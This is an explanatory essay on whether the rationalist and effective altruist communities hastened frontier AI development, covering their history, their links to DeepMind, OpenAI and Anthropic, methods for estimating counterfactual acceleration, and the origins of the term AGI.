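# Whether the rationalist community accelerated frontier AI development

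## The rationalist community, the laboratories and the claim

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who want to reason better and are interested in probability, cognitive bias and the dangers of advanced AI. It grew up in the 2000s around the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, and many of its members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky has warned for about twenty years that machines more intelligent than people would end human life, and he now wants an international treaty to stop anyone building them. Over the same period, he, his readers and his donors helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, find ideas, money and staff. Some critics and some rationalists conclude that the community hastened the technology it feared, while others doubt that the technology arrived much sooner because of it.

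### Three overlapping movements

The rationalists came out of the Singularity movement, an older and wider circle of futurists who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smarter than its makers designs a still smarter one, and so on. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea in a 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil followed in 2005 with a book that was very optimistic about the outcome.

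According to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times profile, Yudkowsky came across these ideas in his youth among the Extropians, an online group of futurists. At the time he wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and was not yet a doomsayer. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, recalled that he seemed to think he was the only person smart enough to build it.

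In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology of the field, the institute stated on its tax forms up to 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The community's first institution thus set out to build such an AI, and turned to warning about AI later, as Yudkowsky came to believe that a friendly machine would be very hard or even impossible to make. In 2013 the institute sold the "Singularity" brand and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

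The community formed on blogs. Yudkowsky posted at length on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and those posts grew into LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky opened in 2009. Scott Alexander, the community's best-known blogger after Yudkowsky, defined it in 2016 as a group of people who met through LessWrong and who befriend, work with and date one another. *Rationalist movement*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, reproduces the passage. Alexander could find no single belief that marks a rationalist, since many outsiders also like Bayesian statistics or hope to overcome human limits through technology. The community, as a circle of friends, has no membership list, so it is hard to decide whether a given investor belonged to it.

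Effective altruism began elsewhere, in moral philosophy. Its adherents try to do the most good with their money and time. They started by measuring how much good charities did, since mosquito nets, for example, might save more lives than grander schemes. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, several of the movement's prominent philosophers then began to value future lives as highly as present ones, a position called longtermism, and AI came to look more pressing to them than malaria or climate change. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a focus in 2016.

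The two groups share many people. In LessWrong's 2023 reader survey, 28% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no. In 2014, 39% of effective altruists who responded to a similar survey had first heard of their movement through LessWrong, but by 2024 that share had fallen to single digits. The Effective Altruism Forum lists the *rationality community* among "communities adjacent to effective altruism".

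Rationalists and effective altruists also disagreed. A commenter on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, a 2026 LessWrong post, described effective altruists as people who "significantly disagreed with MIRI" but made the effort to understand it, and who also had power, wealth and ambition. The disagreement had practical results, with MIRI working on mathematical theory at some distance from the AI companies and Open Philanthropy giving money to one of them.

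### The laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. It is now Google's central AI laboratory. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving in August 2026 to start a company.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2022 its chatbot ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. By December 2026 the company was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

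Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its focus, and its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Its listing later that year implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

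| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias |
| February 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2010 | DeepMind starts in London |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit |
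| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff start Anthropic |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

### The claim and its four parts

Ben Landau-Taylor, an essayist who knew several rationalist leaders in the early 2010s, makes the fullest statement of the charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He asks who has accelerated AI more than the people who speak in dire tones about slowing it down, and he covers ideas, the founding of laboratories, money and staff. His essay is a polemic, and he says he predicted this outcome in 2013, so he has an interest in being proved right. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, adds technical research to the list in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). Together, the two essays make four separate claims.

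1. The network spread the ambition to build AGI. Landau-Taylor argues that rationalists persuaded software entrepreneurs that superintelligent machines were achievable and supremely powerful, and that some of those entrepreneurs drew the obvious conclusion and went to work. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI.

2. The network helped found the laboratories. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. According to Landau-Taylor, the Amodeis cited rationalist ideas about AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

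3. The network funded and staffed them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the rationalists, invested early in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI and received a board seat. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, put $500 million into Anthropic. As for staff, Landau-Taylor dates the recruiting pipeline to 2015, when effective altruists began inviting laboratory leaders to speak and recruit at their conferences. The New York Times reporter who profiled Yudkowsky says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who chose their careers after reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

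4. Members of the network did technical work that made models more capable. Ngo's leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rate as better. Researchers who wanted safe AI developed it for language models at OpenAI, and Ngo argues that it then helped to make ChatGPT usable by the public.

Proving one of these does little to prove the others. A grant record can settle whether Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI, but no such record can settle where an entrepreneur got an idea, because people read many things and remember them selectively. Even all four together would not establish acceleration, because somebody else might have supplied the money, the staff or the technique a little later. Farrell thinks these visions helped inspire the leading models, but he leaves this question open. He compares the believers in AGI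 to Max Weber's Calvinists, whose fear of damnation supposedly got capitalism going. He suggests that the believers' faith may have spurred the creation of models that otherwise looked too speculative and too expensive, but adds "Perhaps not."

### Who counts as a rationalist

Thiel, Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy are central to these accounts, and each counts as rationalist under some definitions but not others.

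Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute, apparently until 2015, and the *Timeline of AI safety* lists him with Tallinn as a key funder of the field's early years. But he is a venture capitalist and does not fit Alexander's picture of people who met on a forum and became friends. Musk, who has cited Yudkowsky's ideas, paid for AI safety work and co-founded OpenAI, also came from outside that circle. Tallinn is the closest of the four to an insider, though his tie to the community is mainly as a funder. Landau-Taylor calls him the most important rationalist donor, and in 2021 alone he gave away between $15 million and $20 million, much of it for AI safety.

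Open Philanthropy is the hardest case to attribute. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times the $3.75 million it gave MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Counting the OpenAI grant as the rationalists' doing would hold them responsible for a decision that some of MIRI's sympathisers now blame on the effective altruists. One commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post wrote that MIRI's research had not made the world's situation much worse, but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had.

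There are two consistent ways to read the claim. The narrow reading covers Yudkowsky, LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and the people who came up through them. The wide reading covers the whole AI safety network of rationalists, effective altruists and their donors. Sorting acts rather than people makes either reading easier to apply. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and that act counts on both readings however Thiel himself is classified, but Thiel's investment counts only on the wide one.

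Most of the sweeping claims in print implicitly rely on the wide reading of "rationalist". Farrell writes that "rationalists and longtermists" founded OpenAI. Landau-Taylor also uses "Rationalist" broadly, but he says only that Yudkowsky's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders, which is a much weaker claim and easier to defend. Josh Marshall, a political journalist new to the subject, went furthest by combining effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism into a single acronym, ERL, in his September 2026 Talking Points Memo article *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*.

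The wide reading makes the claim easier to support, because many of the people who took AGI seriously enough to spend money on it before 2015 had some link to the network. But if every such link counts, the claim gets close to the idea that people who believed in AGI hastened it, which is probably true but not very informative. The narrow reading is more definite about a particular group, but it covers far fewer actions, and some of the inspiration could have come from Vinge or Kurzweil without LessWrong. Axios quoted Altman as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had waited for it all his life. "Singularity" is Vinge and Kurzweil's word, and it was in use before Yudkowsky founded anything. A claim that "the rationalists" sped up AI therefore means little until it is clear which reading applies.

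### What hangs on the answer

Much of the argument is over blame rather than credit, because many people in the network believed that faster progress would leave too little time to make AI safe. Oliver Habryka, who led the team that rebuilt LessWrong, wrote in 2023 that the community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three laboratories. He thought the effect on when advanced AI would arrive was quite large, and he said he would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he was uncertain.

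The economist Tyler Cowen gave the same remarks "a different valence" in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). He congratulated the movements on their influence and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. He also thought that AI safety could not be separated from AI progress, because nobody would take a real interest in safety without progress to worry about. Less friendly outsiders see hypocrisy. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) presented the people who warn of extinction as some of the industry's biggest champions.

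Opinion inside the community has not settled either. A commenter on the 2026 post expected many readers to think it good that Anthropic exists because, although it sped up capabilities, it also did safety work that a different company at the frontier would not have done, and it would probably support a pause. Ngo himself says he is not confident that acceleration was bad for the world. He is troubled that people set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities and, as he sees it, achieved the reverse. He concludes that nobody should trust such people with great power, or a community that fails to hold them to account. His argument depends on the acceleration having happened, whether or not it was harmful.

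The claim also matters in practice, because if the warnings sped up AI development once, people who issue them today have reason to ask whether they are doing it again. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two rationalist leaders in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might inspire people to build AGI faster. He says both found that entirely plausible and gave no argument that the benefits would be greater. This account rests on one man's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, but his worry about the present does not depend on it. The movement now takes the same message to governments, and he expects Washington, once convinced, to develop AI for military purposes instead of stopping it. Cowen similarly predicted in 2023 that talk of doom would put national security officials in charge.

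All of this assumes that someone can tell how AI would have developed without the rationalists. One of Ngo's readers told him that it is easy to point to alignment research that accelerated capabilities, but asked what the balance between alignment and capabilities would be if nobody had tried to do alignment research in public.

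## What counts as acceleration and how to estimate it

Acceleration is how much earlier AI reached a given level of ability than it would have without the rationalist community. The historical record shows only the actual date, so anyone who says that the community sped AI up, or that it made no difference, is guessing at the counterfactual date, usually without stating it.

An estimate has to specify a level of capability, because the size of the speed-up can change over time. The network might have brought ChatGPT forward by a year but a 2026 model by only a month, since developers who started later would have had better chips and could have caught up. Spare hardware is one kind of overhang, meaning unused potential that could later produce a sudden jump. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes temporary from permanent speed-ups of human progress in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*,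 and a claim about AI needs the same distinction.

### From an event to the frontier

An estimate has to establish whether the network caused an event, such as the founding of a laboratory. It also needs to show how much later someone else would have caused it, and how much that delay would have held back the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has. Writers often address only causation. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the effective altruist blogger henryaj argues that members of his movement co-invented RLHF and worked out how predictably language models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. He admits that all of this might have happened anyway. He doubts that anyone else wanted to spend that much on language models, but he does not estimate how much later it would have happened without his movement.

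A simple formula combines the parts:

> Expected acceleration = expected delay to the event without the cause × share of that delay passed on to the frontier

The expected delay is the average of the possible delays, weighted by their probabilities. Take, with invented numbers, an introduction between a laboratory's founders and an investor. Without it, there is a 60% chance that the laboratory starts on time anyway, a 30% chance that it starts one year late and a 10% chance that it starts four years late:

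> (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 0.7 years

The introduction moved the frontier by about two months if a quarter of this delay passes through, and by about eight months if all of it does.

The most likely delay in this example is zero, but the expected delay is more than eight months, and over half of that comes from the 10% chance of a four-year wait. So the introduction can have mattered a good deal even if the network's defenders are right that the founders would probably have found the money elsewhere. The estimate is also most sensitive to the chance of a long wait, where the evidence is worst. It is hard to imagine a document that would show whether the chance of a four-year wait was 10% or 20%, but moving that extra 10% from the chance of no delay would raise the expected delay to 1.1 years.

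The 60% chance that the laboratory starts on time should already include doubts about causation, such as the possibility that the investor might have met the founders at another party. Halving the 0.7-year estimate because the introduction may not have mattered would count the same doubt twice.

How much of a laboratory's delay reaches the frontier depends largely on how close the next developer is. Suppose that the laboratory led the field and a rival was one year behind. A one-year delay would set the frontier back one year, and so would a four-year delay, because the rival would reach the same point after a year. With a 30% chance of the first delay and a 10% chance of the second, the expected acceleration would be (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.4 years, or 57% of the laboratory's own expected delay. This assumes that the rival would have worked at the same pace regardless. If it copied the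 leader's methods, or raised money because of the leader's success, it would have been late too.

Some people have guessed at the result without these steps. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) asked what would have happened if AI safety donors had not funded the laboratories. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people with effective altruist motives had shortened the time to advanced AI by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. He thought the money had a tiny effect by comparison, and said he tended to put the speed-up higher than other people he talked to. Another commenter, Nick Laing, would not have expected effective altruists to make so much difference compared with the people OpenAI would otherwise have employed. Greenblatt gave no breakdown of his estimate, so readers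 cannot tell what he assumed about those replacements.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, more or less assumed that another company would have taken OpenAI's place. In an interview that a commenter quoted in the same thread, he guessed that this company would be doing similar things, and thought OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks. If the other company would have appeared within months, OpenAI caused little acceleration, and its greater interest in safety may well be the larger effect. But his comparison leaves out acceleration, which would be most of OpenAI's effect if the other company had taken five years to appear.

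### Why the links do not add up

Landau-Taylor and Ngo point to many separate links, including introductions, investments, recruits and techniques. Adding up estimates of each link's effect can give a total that is much too low or much too high.

The sum of the separate effects is too low when the links are substitutes. If laboratories A and B reach the same milestone in the same month, and the next developer is three years behind, removing either laboratory causes no delay, but removing both delays the milestone by three years. The separate effects therefore add up to zero. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes the same point about calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so neither made any difference on this measure. He also imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first release does all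 the damage. Each person's separate effect is zero, because the other nine would have done it anyway.

Adding up the effects of individual links gives too high a total when each link was necessary. Sempere describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project would not happen if either donor withdrew, so each is credited with all 15 units, and the credits add up to 30. Similarly, a laboratory may have needed both an introduction and an investment to start on time. If losing either one would have delayed it by a year, and losing both would also have delayed it by a year, then adding the two effects gives two years when the joint effect was only one.

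The same double counting occurs when one cause leads to another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so without OpenAI there would probably be no Anthropic, at least in its present form. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that laboratory A moved the frontier forward by twelve months in total, and that five of those months came through laboratory B, which people founded in reaction to A. Removing B would delay the frontier by five months, and removing A would delay it by twelve, because B would never have existed. Adding these estimates gives seventeen months, although A and B together account for only twelve.

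Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each participant's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. The two substitute laboratories get a year and a half each. In the chain, A gets nine and a half months and B gets two and a half. This seems a fair way to divide blame, but the calculation needs the joint effect as an input, so it can't show when AI would have arrived.

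To estimate the effect on timing, it makes sense to compare actual history with one in which the whole network is missing. The result depends on how broadly "rationalist" is defined. Under the narrow definition, Open Philanthropy and most effective altruists remain and could replace some of what Yudkowsky's circle did, although some of them might never have cared about AI without him. Under the wide definition, they are missing too, so any replacement has to come from outside. The wide definition should therefore give a longer delay in AI development, unless the additional people mostly slowed AI down.

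### Would somebody else have done it?

The classic argument for replacement comes from the history of science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone at almost the same time. Such cases suggest that once the necessary knowledge is in place, someone will take the next step, and it matters little which person does.

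The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 with the hypothesis, quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had a single discoverer. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and other scientists rediscovered them. If Merton was right and his point also applies to companies, close equivalents of DeepMind and RLHF would eventually have appeared.

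Knowing that a discovery would have come sooner or later is not enough to estimate acceleration, which depends on how much later. Ogburn and Thomas dated Newton's calculus to 1671 and Leibniz's to 1676. A historian of science can call those discoveries simultaneous, but a five-year delay would have moved ChatGPT from 2022 to 2027.

The more basic weakness is that a list of duplicated discoveries leaves out the ones that nobody duplicated. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy infers that the risk of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents,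 the rate was around 0.02%.

Clancy turns these rates into delays. If a researcher drops an idea and there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. Somebody else is more likely to publish an important idea, because more people pursue it. The most popular group of proteins, for example, drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10% a year, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%, but the average wait is still about ten years. When people say that something would have happened anyway, they mean roughly a one-year wait, and an average that short requires an annual chance of about 63%.

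These rates may understate how often someone else would have made a discovery, since most people abandon a problem when they hear it has been solved. Cases where researchers didn't hear of each other's results are more informative. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War, and when it ended Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Clancy concludes that central ideas are robust to the loss of their discoverers, but more peripheral ideas are not. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

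AGI was a speculative goal when DeepMind started in 2010, but after ChatGPT its commercial importance was plain to every large technology company. Help given in 2010 was therefore probably harder to replace than help given in 2023. On the other hand, without that early help, others would have had more time to make up the delay before the most capable models were built. The history of science does not show which consideration is stronger.

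Merton qualified the argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians see the scientists who succeeded and usually do not know how many others tried and failed. When fewer people work on a problem, the solution may take a long time. He also thought that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so an exceptional person can be replaced, but not quickly.

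Landau-Taylor says the rationalists persuaded other people to try to build AGI. If so, some of the founders and researchers who look like replacements were in the field because of the rationalist network, and there would have been fewer of them without it. Counting the rivals that actually existed would then overstate how quickly someone else would have stepped in, which would weaken the argument that simultaneous discovery clears the rationalists of accelerating AI.

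### What the evidence can contribute

Most kinds of evidence bear on only one part of the formula.

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| History of the idea | Whether founders could have got the ambition to build AGI elsewhere | Influence leaves few traces |
| Founding records | Whether the network supplied the money, contacts and staff, and how badly a laboratory needed them | Offers that nobody had to make are missing |
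| Leaders' statements | Whether founders believe that the network influenced them | Memory, flattery and self-interest |
| Technical record | Who developed a method, and who else was close | Unpublished work is missing |
| Laboratories outside the network | Length of the delay and the share passed on | Outsiders may have copied insiders |
| Trend and replication data | How quickly others catch up | The trend may include the network's own effect |
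| Signs of restraint | Delays to subtract from the total | A postponed release may not slow research |
| The community's own judgment | The whole formula, as an informed guess | People who know one another share assumptions |

Laboratories outside the network provide the best evidence for an upper limit on the acceleration. If one of them reached the same capability eighteen months after the leader, without drawing on the network's ideas, money, staff or published results, then the network brought that capability forward by at most eighteen months. The more the outside laboratory relied on the network, the weaker this limit becomes, and a laboratory that entered the race because ChatGPT had succeeded provides no limit.

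## How artificial general intelligence became an engineering goal

Landau-Taylor claims that rationalists gave software entrepreneurs the ambition to build AGI, but researchers had wanted to build a thinking machine since the 1950s, decades before Yudkowsky began writing about the Singularity in 1996 and LessWrong opened in 2009. By the 1990s, though, few researchers expected to do it themselves. The claim makes more sense if it means that the rationalists, or the wider Singularity movement, made a few people confident that a company could start on AGI right away and finish it within a working life.

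### From forecast to project

Vinge wrote his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after, but he offered no design or plan. On the Extropians' mailing list, where Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also posted, his prediction was one of many topics, along with nanotechnology and freezing the dead.

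In 1996, while still a teenager, Yudkowsky said his aim was to "accelerate the Singularity", and he did not turn to safety until after 2000. Anyone he won over in those years therefore counts as evidence of acceleration, whether or not his later warnings backfired. He had a small audience, though, and no working system to show them.

In the late 1990s, Goertzel's New York firm, Webmind, was already trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. It employed Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel moved in the same futurist circles as Yudkowsky, but Webmind was older than the Singularity Institute. An even earlier project was Cyc, which the computer scientist Pei Wang (2007) lists in *Artificial General Intelligence*. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 and moved it into its own company in the 1990s. Its team expected to write out at least a million common-sense facts as the groundwork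 for a general AI. So by 2000 at least two companies had taken general AI as a goal, and neither got that goal from the rationalists.

### The visit to Webmind

The two accounts of Yudkowsky's visit to Webmind in 2000 seem to conflict. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman reports that Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, dates his serious interest in superintelligence to a talk Yudkowsky gave there. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky came to persuade the company to stop or, failing that, to think hard about how to make AGI safe.

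Both accounts can be true, since Goertzel describes what Yudkowsky wanted and Legg describes what he himself took away. Anyone who argues that a machine is too dangerous to build has to argue first that it would work, and a listener may accept only that part. Yudkowsky also sent a mixed message himself. Goertzel remembers that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed off Flare, a programming language he was developing specifically to create AGI.

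Goertzel's account may be unreliable. He wrote it twenty-five years later, in a hostile response to the book Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025. A plea to stop also seems inconsistent with Yudkowsky's founding of an institute in 2000 to build such an AI. Goertzel may have placed a later argument in an earlier meeting, although the detail about Flare suggests that he does remember Yudkowsky as he was in 2000.

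Legg has also given a different origin for his views. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he first formed his beliefs about when AGI would arrive. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would therefore become more valuable, which gave people a strong reason to look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable and attract further investment. Legg reasoned that if researchers found such algorithms, then in the 2020s they could train models on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. About twenty years later, the laboratories were working much as he had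 described.

TIME reports that Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, where he began a doctorate in 2003 and wrote a thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". By then he had worked at an AGI company, heard Yudkowsky's talk and read Kurzweil's book, in that order. Without the talk, he would still have been an AGI programmer who read Kurzweil a year later. Since Kurzweil was an optimist, Yudkowsky seems a likelier source for Legg's worry about AGI than for his belief that it was coming. This is a guess about Legg's thinking, but it makes the Webmind visit weaker evidence of acceleration than it first appears.

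### A name for the goal

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. It warned about weapons that self-replicating factories and advanced AI might make possible. Gubrud feared that roughly equal rivals would feel pressure to start a military build-up first, and that the danger would be greatest just as the new technologies emerged. None of the people who later popularized the term had heard of his paper.

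In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says that around 2002 he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that everyone else was working on weak AI, and John Searle had already used it in philosophy for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

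Legg meant "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to name a field of research. In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he says he wanted a label for "the old dream of AI", a system that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics, when most AI programs did one job, such as playing poker. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine. This change matters more than who thought of the phrase, because a company can promise investors a machine and hire people to build it, whereas a field of study is never finished. Legg now thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to define the term at the start.

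In their description of the book, Goertzel and Pennachin set AGI apart from ordinary AI research as work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005, but the publisher gives November 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006. Wang, who edited a later AGI collection with Goertzel, says the group started its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because mainstream AI researchers did not accept its outlook.

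Rationalists were part of this small field but did not run it. Yudkowsky's chapter in the book was about how to engineer minds and make them safe. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, served for a time as head of research at the Singularity Institute, the institute that worried most about it. He and Yudkowsky disagreed on most fundamentals, and he left on friendly terms. The field gave the laboratories the term AGI and one of their founders, Legg, but much less of their technology. Goertzel and his colleagues mostly worked on designs that joined separate parts for memory, reasoning and learning, while the large language models of the 2020s came out of deep learning, which trains big neural networks on data. Goertzel still thinks that language models lack the structure needed for AGI.

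### Kurzweil and the Singularity Summits

Kurzweil reached far more people than any of this did. In his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, he extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI by about 2029. He also went well beyond what most engineers would endorse. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his hope that an AI will one day gather his dead father's DNA, send tiny robots into Kurzweil's brain to collect memories of his father, and produce a program he can talk to.

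Even so, the book impressed some people who later became influential. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile in which Dario Amodei, just after reading it in 2007, told a friend at Princeton that the Singularity could happen within their lifetimes. The philosopher Émile Torres, now one of the movement's harshest critics, read it at about the same time. The risks horrified Torres at first, but Torres came to think that nothing could stop the technology, then embraced it and later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant. Torres now rejects the argument, but its appeal is easy to understand, since someone who believes that a machine is inevitable has little reason not to help build it.

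The Singularity Institute brought Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's followers together at the Singularity Summits, conferences it ran from 2006 to 2012. Outsiders could hardly tell the two groups apart. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer admits that his 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

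At the 2009 Summit, Kurzweil spoke on the exponential growth of information technology and Bela Nagy compared methods of forecasting technical progress, according to an attendee's notes in Discover. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel, who had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", now said that seven years remained, if people really tried. He closed by telling the audience that the project needed money and C++ programmers. The reporter was unimpressed, and remarked that Goertzel's examples of useful AI programs were the same kind that had led AI researchers to give up more ambitious goals a few decades before.

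Hassabis spoke in 2010, at the Summit where DeepMind's founders also met Thiel. A magazine profile republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him starting a sentence about approaches to building something, stalling, and then saying "AGI". The writer takes the pause to mean he had just realised he was announcing his ambition aloud, though he may have been nervous. Either way, Hassabis had the ambition before he came. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography, he had decided to build AGI by the end of his doctorate and then turned to Legg for help. The Summits gave people like him an audience and an introduction or two, so they mattered more for money and contacts than as the source of the goal.

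The summits also gave the rationalists a place to recruit. Zack Davis, a rationalist blogger, first met Michael Vassar, who later ran the institute, at a gathering of Overcoming Bias readers after the 2008 Summit in San Jose. But the ideas had not yet spread far among working developers. When Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the institute's output, Tallinn said that its most important contribution by far was to point out the problem of making AI friendly, and that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it. One exception he gave was Moshe Looks, whom he called the lead AGI developer at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them to admit he was right.

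Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the warnings to general readers in 2014. Goertzel, who rejects the book's argument, says that every idea in it appeared earlier and more thoroughly in Yudkowsky's writing, in less academic language. He offers this as an impression and does not compare passages. If he is right, Yudkowsky deserves some of the credit or blame for what readers such as Elon Musk did next. The book came out too late to influence the founding of DeepMind, but it could have affected OpenAI.

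### Why engineers might have listened to Yudkowsky

Davis thinks the rationalists succeeded where Kurzweil failed. He made the case in an August 2025 email to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the movement and compared it to a religion. If the appeal were religious, Davis argued, Kurzweil should have had more influence, because he promised immortality and abundance. In Davis's view, Yudkowsky persuaded people in Silicon Valley because he wrote about probability and evidence, in terms that engineers already trusted. Davis gives the example of a weather forecaster, who should be right about seven times in ten when predicting a 70% chance of sun. Rationalists hold that the same discipline applies to events that have never happened before, such as an AI catastrophe. Readers who accepted the method could then treat AGI as an ordinary question about the future, like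 an asteroid strike. Davis suspects this is why Yudkowsky had to go back and write the Sequences, a long course in reasoning published as blog posts, before people would listen to his arguments about AI.

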